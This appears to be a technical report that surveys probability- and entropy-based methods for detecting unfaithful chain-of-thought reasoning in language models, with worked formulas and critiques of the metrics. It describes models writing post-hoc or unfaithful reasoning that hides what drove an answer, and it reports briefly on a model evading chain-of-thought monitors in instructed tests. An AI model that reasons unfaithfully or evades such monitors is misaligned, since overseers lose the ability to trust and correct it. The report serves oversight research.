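# Token probabilities and entropy as signs of unfaithful reasoning in language models

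## What faithful reasoning means and what a model's probabilities can show

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the simple example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model uses the Pythagorean theorem to work out the hypotenuse (13 cm), adds up the three sides and answers 30 cm. But it could have reached that answer some other way and written steps that merely fit it, even though a reader would naturally take the steps as an account of how it got there.

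Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Since 2023 several groups have tried to detect unfaithful chains of thought using the probabilities that the model already computes for each possible next word. Results from tests in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been poor.

The problem matters now because developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) describes such monitoring and reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so.

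### Logits, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it processes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

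Suppose the triangle chain has reached "5 + 12 + 13 =" and only three tokens can come next: "30" with a logit of 2, "32" with a logit of 1 and "25" with a logit of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them.

The model then draws a token from this distribution, or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps in a chain of thought can influence the answer. For example, a 13 written in one step makes a 30 more probable later. The prompt also remains in the input throughout, so the answer can depend on the written steps, on the question directly, or on both. The text alone does not show how much each contributed.

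The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A distribution that strongly favors one of three tokens, such as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.16 bits. A more even one, such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, has 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 reached when all three tokens are equally likely. The triangle example above has 1.20 bits.

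Token entropy is this quantity computed for the next token. Answer entropy is the same quantity computed over final answers, and it can be measured in two ways that can give very different results. The first uses the probabilities of the possible answers at the point where the model gives its answer. The second samples many complete chains from the model and counts how often each answer occurs. If seven chains out of ten end in 30 and three in 32, the entropy over sampled answers is 0.88 bits. Yet within each chain, the model may put almost all of its probability on one answer by the time it gives it, so the entropy at the answer token would be near zero.

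### Faithful, correct and plausible

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chains of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They worried that a judge might read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it. They also argued that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and not faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

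Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted a graded notion of faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something, but most tests of detectors use yes-or-no labels.

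Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label chains of thought from four models, using visible clues such as contradictions and missing steps. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains that ended in a correct answer to be unfaithful. They judged 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer to be faithful, since the model made a mistake and the text shows it. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires the steps to be sound, so a chain that openly shows a mistake in reasoning would not count as faithful. Shen and colleagues, like Jacovi and Goldberg, don't require soundness, and this looser definition is more useful for asking whether a text reveals what a model did.

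A chain of thought can be unfaithful in several ways, and a signal that catches one may well miss another.

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning written to justify an answer the model had already reached. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the release dates of two films, then asked the same question the other way round. The model answered Yes 25 times out of 25 to one version and 23 times out of 25 to the other, and it gave different dates for one of the films to fit its answers. The researchers acknowledge that the change of wording might instead make the model recall different facts, which then really do determine the answer. They think this is less likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's internal state before the reasoning began.

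In broken or skipped reasoning, the written steps do not connect to each other or to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later uses 13 when adding up the three sides, without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps, so the model must have done some of the computation without writing it down.

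The remaining case is the unmentioned hint, a cue in the prompt that changes the answer but that the chain of thought never mentions. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model's last step now gives 32 and the chain of thought never mentions that line, the reader can't tell where the 32 came from.

These categories overlap, and they match faithfulness only loosely. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might do a sum internally and then write out that same sum, which would be post-hoc but faithful.

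### The hint test

Unmentioned hints have become the standard way of producing unfaithful chains on demand, because here the experimenter knows something about the cause of the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. Anthropic, which later ran it on its own Claude models, compares it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student's written working mentions the note. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write it out as a procedure:

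1. Give the model a multiple-choice question, let it write a chain of thought, and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint to the prompt that points to it.
3. Let the model write a new chain of thought and a new answer.
4. Keep the case only if the answer has switched to the hinted option.
5. Have an LLM judge (a second language model, prompted for the task) read the new chain and decide whether it mentions the hint. If it does, the chain counts as faithful, otherwise as unfaithful.

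The hints range from bland to alarming. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, fake metadata containing the answer, grading code that accepts only C, and a notice that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system. The judge applies a separate criterion to each hint. For the professor hint, any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford satisfies the criterion.

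The labels are usable but somewhat noisy. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their manual annotations 80% of the time. They also raise a deeper objection, that a missing mention of the hint may only mean the explanation is incomplete. A short text cannot list every influence on a computation spread across a whole network, and the hint may have shaped the written steps without appearing in them.

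*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether the text mentions a cue from tests of whether the answer depends on the text. The hint test is the first kind, and many probability measures are the second. A model that reasons step by step from a hint to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint will fail the hint test but pass a test of whether its answer depends on the text.

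### The appeal of probabilities, and the access they need

An LLM judge sees only the text. If a chain of thought is fluent but leaves out the real cause of the answer, a judge that doesn't already know the cause has little evidence of the omission. The hint test avoids this problem by planting the cause as a hint, so researchers know what the chain of thought should mention. With an ordinary question, nobody knows which cause to look for.

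Token probabilities might help detect unfaithful reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a route from prompt to chain of thought to answer, and the typical failure as a shortcut from prompt straight to answer. If a model has taken the shortcut, its answer should be about as probable before the reasoning as after it, however good the reasoning sounds. Checking this requires no second model to read the text. It also takes little extra compute, because the model already computes token probabilities as it writes, and asking it for an answer partway through adds only a few tokens.

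The experimenter needs access to the model's token probabilities and, for most methods, must also be able to give the model a partial chain of thought and force an answer from it. Measuring entropy along the text requires only the probabilities. In a typical measurement, Lanham and colleagues took a finished chain of thought, appended a fixed request for the single most likely answer, followed by the opening words of the reply, and read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token. To see what the model would have answered earlier, they cut the chain short and repeated the procedure, a method called early answering.

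Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all of this, but many closed models offer only part of it. Arcuschin and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study because OpenAI has never shown those models' raw reasoning. Shen and colleagues could run early answering on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash because it compares answers and needs no probabilities. They report no scores for the probability-based methods on either model. Their benchmark's evidence on those methods comes from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

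### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector flags some chains of thought as unfaithful. Shen and colleagues' counts allow a worked example with a deliberately crude detector, which flags a chain whenever its final answer is wrong:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (answer wrong) | 204 | 189 |
| Not flagged (answer correct) | 185 | 605 |

Precision is the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful, 204 of 393, or 0.52. Recall is the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags, 204 of 389, also 0.52. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.52.

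Cohen's kappa compares the detector's agreement with the labels to the agreement expected by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The crude detector agrees with the experts on 809 of 1,183 chains, or 68.4%. A detector that flagged the same number of chains at random would agree on 55.7%. Kappa is therefore 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

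AUROC applies to detectors that give a score instead of a flag. It is the chance that a random unfaithful case scores higher than a random faithful one, with ties counting half. If two unfaithful chains score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the unfaithful chain scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that faithful cases tend to score higher than unfaithful ones. The crude detector, treated as a score of 1 or 0, has an AUROC of 0.64.

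This is a little concerning because the crude detector checks only whether the answer was right. Any signal that tracks correctness, as a model's confidence often does, will score somewhat better on these data even if it doesn't measure faithfulness.

F1 has a further trap. Let p be the share of chains that are unfaithful, and let a detector flag every single one. Its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

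F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

For a detector that flags every chain, observed and expected agreement with the labels both equal p, the share of chains that are unfaithful, so kappa is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pairing is a tie. On Shen and colleagues' data, p is 389/1,183, or about 0.33, and flagging everything scores an F1 of 0.49, only slightly below the 0.52 of the rule in the table. This baseline F1 rises with p, from 0.18 when one chain in ten is unfaithful to 0.67 when half are, so an F1 of 0.45 would be well above the baseline in the first case and well below it in the second.

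## 2023 to 2024: from cutting reasoning short to tracing the answer's probability

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, cutting the reasoning short should not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues based their 2023 early answering test on this idea, and later probability measures reuse much of the test's design.

One of their questions concerns a fictional people, the Huhulians. 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The model's chain of thought had four sentences, which run roughly as follows:

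1. 30% of Huhulians have a TV.
2. Of those, 24% have four or more.
3. 24% of 30% is 7.2%.
4. So the answer is (D).

To find out when the model arrived at (D), Lanham and colleagues asked for its answer with no reasoning, then with sentence 1, then with sentences 1 and 2, and so on up to the full chain, so a four-sentence chain gives five answers. They recorded how often each early answer matched the answer after the full chain. If the answers match from the start, the later sentences made no difference, and they take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

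They ran the test on a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Three contain school science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA). The others contain algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from China's civil service exam (LogiQA), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), text completion (HellaSwag) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

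### The area over the curve

Suppose we plot the share of answers that match the full chain's answer against the share of the chain the model has seen. The curve always ends at 100%, because the full chain's answer matches itself. If the answer never changes, the curve is a flat line at 100%. If the answer keeps changing until late in the chain, the curve stays low for most of its length and leaves a large gap above it.

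Lanham and colleagues use the size of that gap, the area over the curve, as their score. A score of 0 means the reasoning never changed the answer, and a higher score means more answers changed, or they changed later. The researchers computed the area separately for chains of each length, then averaged the results, weighting each length by how often it occurred.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
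|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, and the early answers rarely matched the final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning. On the three science tasks, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

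Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the score was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA has the second highest score. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the score is higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped. This makes sense because the score counts changes of answer in either direction. A chain of thought that changes a correct answer to a wrong one raises the score just as much as one that corrects a mistake.

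In a second test, the researchers had another model write a mistake into one sentence of the chain, let the original model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. Scores ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy, and the tasks fell in almost the same order as in the first test.

They also checked two other ways in which a chain of thought might mislead. To test whether the extra tokens simply give the model more room to compute, whatever their content, they replaced the chain with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve. To test whether the model hides useful information in its choice of words, they had another model paraphrase the chain, and accuracy stayed about the same. So where this model's reasoning text helped, it seems to have done so through its ordinary meaning.

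These results don't show that the high-scoring chains were faithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can only rule out particular ways of being unfaithful.

### Larger models changed their answers less

To test whether other models would rely more on their reasoning for the same questions, Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Running every truncation on every model would have taken too much compute, so they compared only each model's answer with no reasoning and its answer with the full chain, which are the first and last points of the curve.

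The researchers expected larger models to rely on their reasoning less, because a model that can already answer a question has less need to work it out in writing. The results mostly matched, with the 13-billion-parameter model changing its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. But on six of the eight, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the smallest models weren't capable enough to use a chain of thought.

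The researchers used addition problems to control difficulty more finely, having the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Larger models changed their answers less often at every difficulty, and models of every size changed theirs less often on easier problems.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning, and that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a smaller model. They tested one company's models on reasoning a few sentences long. They measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning text, which is only indirect evidence about whether the text is faithful.

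### Why changes of answer lose information

In their early answering test, Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the model's top answer changed, not the probability the model computed for each option.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, explain the problem with checking only whether a model's top answer changes. Such a test records a change if an option becomes the top answer when its probability rises from 49% to 51%, but it may record nothing when the probability rises from 1% to 49%, a far larger shift in the model's prediction.

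They were working on a different test, in which the experimenter inserts a word into the question and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. To measure how much the inserted word matters, they compare the model's probabilities before and after using the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P and Q are the two distributions, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to answers that had none before.

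In one example, the model reads that four horses are pulling a carriage and must judge whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. It gives 75.0% to "neutral" (maybe true), 23.6% to "contradiction" and 0.1% to "entailment". After the researchers describe the horses as joyous, neutral falls to 4.9%, contradiction rises to 94.4% and entailment stays at 0.1%. The distance is half of 0.701 + 0.708 + 0, or about 0.70. The new explanation mentions that the horses are joyous, as a faithful one should.

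Siegel and colleagues then ask whether explanations mention words with a large effect more often than words with a small one. Let Iᵢ be the distance for insertion i, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Their score is the correlation between the two:

CEF = Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σᵢ (Mᵢ − M̄)²]

Ī and M̄ are averages over all the insertions. The name stands for correlational explanatory faithfulness. A score of 0 means that the mentions carry no information about which words mattered.

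The old test gave Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested, its best result on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Its explanations there failed to mention only 24% of the inserted words that had changed its answer, compared with 29% on e-SNLI, the source of the horse example. On the new score, the model did worse on ECQA than on e-SNLI, with a correlation of only 0.08 compared with 0.41. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered.

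This is good evidence against counting mentions alone, but weaker evidence for using probabilities, because Siegel and colleagues changed two things at once and the ECQA result seems to come mainly from comparing important words with unimportant ones. The arithmetic argument for probabilities doesn't depend on this evidence, and it also applies to early answering. A sentence that raises the final answer's probability from 5% to 45% may account for most of the reasoning's effect on that answer, but if another option still has 50%, the model's top answer hasn't changed.

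### A score for a single chain

Probabilities also give a finer measure for judging whether to trust a particular chain of thought. With yes-or-no matching, a single chain of four sentences gives only a handful of results, and a smooth curve appears only after averaging over many chains.

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) needed such a score to select a model's most faithful chains and give them back to it as examples. They kept the early-answering procedure but recorded the probability of the final answer after each step, which gives an answer-probability curve for every chain. Their score is again the area over the curve.

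They define the score in words. To write it as a formula, let a be the final answer, q the question and s₁, …, sₙ the steps, and let

pᵢ = p(a | q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

so that p₀ is the probability of the answer before any reasoning. If we join the points with straight lines, the area over the curve is

AOC = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ)/2

For GPT-3.5 Turbo with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the average score was 0.64 on AQuA, 0.40 on LogiQA and 0.30 on TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.63 on AQuA and 0.23 on TruthfulQA. As in 2023, the algebra problems scored much higher than the others. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because an answer's probability can be well below 1 even when that answer is already the model's first choice, which leaves more area above the curve.

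Ley and colleagues then tried to raise the score by putting high-scoring chains in the prompt, training on them, and editing the model's activations as it ran, but none of these methods worked reliably. Prompting with high-scoring chains usually raised the score but often lowered accuracy. Training Llama on TruthfulQA also raised the score, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

They describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. Another possible explanation is that the score goes up whenever the model becomes less sure of its final answer early on, so training that only made the model worse at answering directly would look like an improvement in faithfulness. Conversely, strong models may score low because they can answer well without reasoning. GPT-4 was as accurate on TruthfulQA without reasoning as with it, and Ley and colleagues note that this leads to a low score by definition.

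### Answer tracing

The area over the curve reduces the whole curve to one number, and so loses track of which step moved the answer. Answer tracing uses the individual changes instead. The change at step i is

Δᵢ = p(a | q, s₁, …, sᵢ) − p(a | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

This is how much the answer's probability rises or falls when the model is given one more step. The step-removal score differs because it measures the effect of deleting that step from a finished chain, where the later steps remain.

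Suppose we trace two chains of four steps each. The numbers below are invented, but curve A could come from the Huhulian question and curve B from a question that is easy for the model.

| Reasoning so far | Curve A | Change | Curve B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | | 0.93 | |
| Step 1 | 0.32 | +0.02 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| Steps 1 to 2 | 0.35 | +0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.80 | +0.45 | 0.95 | +0.01 |
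| Steps 1 to 4 | 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.96 | +0.01 |

For curve A, the averages of neighbouring points are 0.31, 0.335, 0.575 and 0.875. Their mean is 0.524, so the area over the curve is about 0.48. For curve B, the same calculation gives about 0.06.

On the intended reading, chain A is probably faithful and chain B probably isn't. In A, the first two steps only restate the question and hardly change the answer's probability. The third does the multiplication, and the probability jumps by 0.45, as we would expect if the model were using the written calculation. In B, the answer already had a probability of 0.93 before the model wrote anything, and the four steps together added only 0.03. The reasoning looks as if the model wrote it to fit an answer it already had, though it is disputed whether a flat curve means the reasoning is unfaithful.

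The last step of chain A states the answer outright, so the increase of 0.15 may mean only that the model can copy a letter from the line above. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its answer at the end of the chain, so they avoided paraphrasing whole chains.

This can badly distort the area score. For example, a chain with three irrelevant sentences followed by "The answer is (D)" might give probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.95. The area over this curve is 0.62, well above the 0.48 of the chain that did the calculation. The individual changes at least show that the whole increase came from the last sentence. Their sum doesn't help, because it always equals the last probability minus the first, which is 0.65 both here and in chain A. Someone still has to find the sentence where the jump happens and read it.

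### Where the method comes from

The origin of answer tracing is a little unclear. Shen and colleagues, who later tested it against human labels, credit *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). That paper is a broad survey and benchmark of text, image and vision-language models. It has sections on topics such as hallucination, flattery, jailbreaks, fairness and privacy, but none devoted to whether chains of thought are faithful.

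The main parts of this method predate Huang and colleagues, who are usually cited for it. Lanham and colleagues truncated reasoning chains in 2023, and Ley and colleagues traced the curve of the answer's probability along a single chain in 2024. The only remaining step was to take the differences between successive points on that curve. Shen and colleagues cite Ley's and Siegel's papers as examples of what they call logit-based methods.

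### Whose answer, and what should rise?

Published descriptions leave two things open, and both can change the verdict on a chain.

It isn't always clear whether the traced answer is the model's own or the correct one. Ley and colleagues define their score using the final answer the model gives after the full chain, but the caption to their main example describes faithful reasoning as gradually raising the probability of the correct answer. When the model is wrong, these two answers differ, and reasoning that raises the probability of one can lower the probability of the other.

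Suppose the model makes a mistake on the Huhulian question and reasons its way to 24%, which is option (B). The probability of (B) might go 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.85, 0.96, while the probability of the correct option (D) goes 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.06, 0.02. If we trace (B), the chain looks much like chain A and counts as faithful, which seems right because the text openly shows the mistake that led to the answer. If we trace (D), the probability falls at every step, so the chain counts as unfaithful. Yet the area over the curve for (D) is 0.75, so the area score would rate the chain as more faithful than chain A.

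Tracing the probability of the correct answer therefore confuses faithfulness with correctness. It also requires an answer key, which nobody has for the questions where a detector would be most useful. It is better to trace the probability of the model's own answer, as in the formulas above.

The descriptions also differ on what should rise. Ley and colleagues write of a gradual rise in the probability itself, while Shen and colleagues describe logit-based methods as analysing variations, which suggests that the size of the changes matters. Taken literally, neither rule gives the intended reading of the two curves. If a faithful chain is one whose probability never falls, curve B passes along with curve A. If it is one whose changes get larger from step to step, curve A fails because its last change is smaller than the one before.

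A working detector needs a looser test, such as a minimum size for the largest change in the answer's probability or for its total rise. A minimum that suits algebra problems with five options may not suit true-or-false questions, where guessing already gives the answer a probability of about 0.5 and leaves less room for it to rise.

### Do these scores just measure accuracy?

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) raised the first serious objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes on the same eight question sets, using three families of openly available models (Llama 2, FLAN and Pythia DPO) that ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

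Their starting point is the simplified score from that comparison, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning:

U = (number of questions with the same answer) / (number of questions)

A high U is supposed to mean unfaithful reasoning. At first, the results partly matched the earlier pattern, since larger models seemed to rely less on their reasoning. Among the Pythia models, U fell as size increased up to about 1 billion parameters and then rose. Among the Llama 2 models, it rose with size from the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. However, the turning point was not at 13 billion parameters, where it had been for Anthropic's models.

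Then the researchers noticed that weak models often favor a particular letter. A model that always picks (A) will give the same answer with and without reasoning, but this has nothing to do with post-hoc reasoning. To correct for it, they shuffled the answer options, asked the model again without reasoning, and measured N, the share of questions on which it picked the same letter as before. Their corrected score is U/N.

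Suppose two models both have a U of 0.9 on questions with four options. The first nearly always picks (A), so its N is also about 0.9 and its corrected score is 1. The second picks the right answer even when the options are reordered, so it chooses the same letter only about a quarter of the time. Its N is about 0.25 and its corrected score is 3.6. The correction makes the weak, biased model look much less unfaithful than the capable one.

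The corrected score rose with accuracy. Across all combinations of model and question set, a linear fit on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues argue that this correlation is strong enough to cast doubt on the score as a measure of unfaithfulness. If the score did measure unfaithfulness, capable models would be reasoning differently from their written explanations in almost every case where they do a task well, however sensible those explanations look. The objection does not apply to the uncorrected score that Lanham and colleagues used, for which accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation.

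Some of the link with accuracy is arithmetic, because whenever a model is right both with and without reasoning, its two answers match. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time either way, so reasoning could have changed at most 8% of its answers, regardless of what was happening inside the model.

Bentham and colleagues did not test the area over the curve, but it seems to have the same problem. In the table of Lanham and colleagues' results above, the tasks with the lowest scores are the ones the model did best on without reasoning. The correlation between the two columns is −0.94. The table covers only eight tasks and one model, but the score is probably not independent of ability.

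The best defense of the score is that a measure of reliance on reasoning should vary with ability, because more capable models have less need to reason before answering. Lanham and colleagues predicted this before they compared model sizes. But this defends the score only as a measure of reliance, and the disagreement is about whether low reliance means unfaithful reasoning. Lanham and colleagues treated it as a sign of unfaithfulness when they concluded that larger models reason less faithfully, although they accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

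Another reply to Bentham and colleagues is that they compared averages over whole sets of questions, while answer tracing works on single chains. Two chains that both end in the right answer can have curves as different as A and B. Ley and colleagues' results give this some support. GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar accuracy on AQuA (60%) and TruthfulQA (64%), but its average scores were 0.64 and 0.30, so accuracy with reasoning doesn't determine the score. Accuracy without reasoning might still explain much of the gap, since solving an algebra problem in one go is harder than recalling a fact.

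Settling this takes chains for which somebody has judged faithfulness separately from correctness, as Shen and colleagues' experts did.

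## 2024 to 2026: measuring how much information the reasoning carries

Information gain measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the reasoning text. It ignores the answer, unlike answer tracing, which takes the reasoning text as given and follows the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) developed the measure in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* while studying why written reasoning helps a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and why models sometimes reach a right answer after wrong reasoning. Shen and colleagues cite the paper as the source of the measure under its original title, *Towards Faithful Chain-of-Thought*.

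Li and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B) on nine question sets, three each in mathematics, formal logic and common sense. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and least in common sense. It also helped more on questions the models usually got wrong without it.

### The definition

In information theory, the information gain from learning X is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of Y:

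IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Li and colleagues take Y to be the chain of thought C and X to be the question Q. They compute the two entropies from the tokens c₁, …, cₙ that the model actually wrote:

H(C) = −Σᵢ p(cᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) log p(cᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

H(C | Q) = −Σᵢ p(cᵢ | Q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) log p(cᵢ | Q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

To compute them, we run the model over the finished chain twice, once with the question in front and once without. We add up the probabilities of the written tokens in each run, then take the difference between the two sums. Shen and colleagues use the same formula in their benchmark, where it was a poor detector.

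Li and colleagues interpret a high score as meaning that the chain draws mostly on the question and adds little of its own.

### A low score can be good or bad

Information gain was lowest on mathematics, where reasoning helped most, and highest on commonsense tasks, where it helped least. Li and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is most useful when it supplies information that the question doesn't already contain, which would make a low score a good sign.

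Li and colleagues found the opposite in formal logic. They checked by hand 50 Llama-3.1-8B chains from each of six question sets, and counted a chain as unfaithful if it was wrong but the answer was right, or the other way round. Nearly all the mismatches were wrong chains with right answers. There were 7 mismatches on ProofWriter and 17 on ProntoQA, the two logic sets, and at most 2 on each of the other four. They then compared information gain on 200 logic samples, and the unfaithful chains scored lower than the faithful ones.

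A low score went with useful reasoning in one comparison and with unfaithful reasoning in the other. These results can both hold, since one comparison is between tasks and the other is within a task. But a cutoff chosen on logic problems might flag a large share of good mathematical reasoning as unfaithful.

The logic result is also weaker evidence about faithfulness than it looks, because the score may have measured whether the chain was correct. The faithful group contained only correct chains with correct answers, while the unfaithful group contained almost only wrong chains. It would be better to compare wrong chains that led to right answers with wrong chains that led to wrong ones. Li and colleagues include an average over all samples, which was also higher than the unfaithful group's, but that average includes correct chains too.

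Their definition would also classify post-hoc reasoning as faithful whenever the chain and the answer are both correct.

Li and colleagues also sampled several chains for each question and weighted each chain's vote for the final answer by its information gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, this weighting alone gave 95.0% accuracy on ProntoQA, compared with 93.2% for an ordinary majority vote, and 60.2% on ProofWriter, compared with 60.6%.

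### Problems with the formula

The problems below come from working through the formula and are not published findings.

The entropy of the next token is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but the formula keeps only the term for the token the model wrote. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.40. If a single other token has the remaining 0.60, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms, as in the rest of this report). If 600 other tokens share the 0.60 equally, the entropy is 4.51. The formula gives 0.37 in both cases.

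We can estimate entropy using only the written tokens, because averaging −log p over tokens drawn from the model's distribution gives the entropy. But the formula averages −p log p over those draws, which weights each token by p a second time, so the result is not the entropy.

The extra factor matters because −p log p rises from 0 to a peak of 0.37 at p = 1/e (also about 0.37), then falls back to 0 at p = 1. If the question makes an improbable token moderately probable, the formula therefore gives a higher uncertainty.

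The table compares this with the log-ratio, log(p with the question / p without it), which always rises when the question makes a token more probable.

| p without the question | p with the question | Contribution to information gain | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 3.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | +0.32 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.003 | 4.55 |

In the top row, the token becomes 40 times more likely, but the information gain falls. In the middle row, the token becomes 2.4 times more likely, and the information gain rises by the same amount. In the bottom row, the question turns a very unlikely token into a nearly certain one, and the information gain barely changes.

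This affects the tokens that depend most on the question. In the chain about the Huhulians and their TVs, a model would almost never write "Huhulians" without seeing the question, but may be close to certain to write it after seeing the question. If we treat the word as a single token and its probability rises from almost zero to 0.95, it contributes about −0.05. The same will often be true of names and numbers from the question. Mathematics problems are full of them, so the formula may account for part of the low scores that Li and colleagues found there. Recomputing the scores with the log-ratio would show how large that part is.

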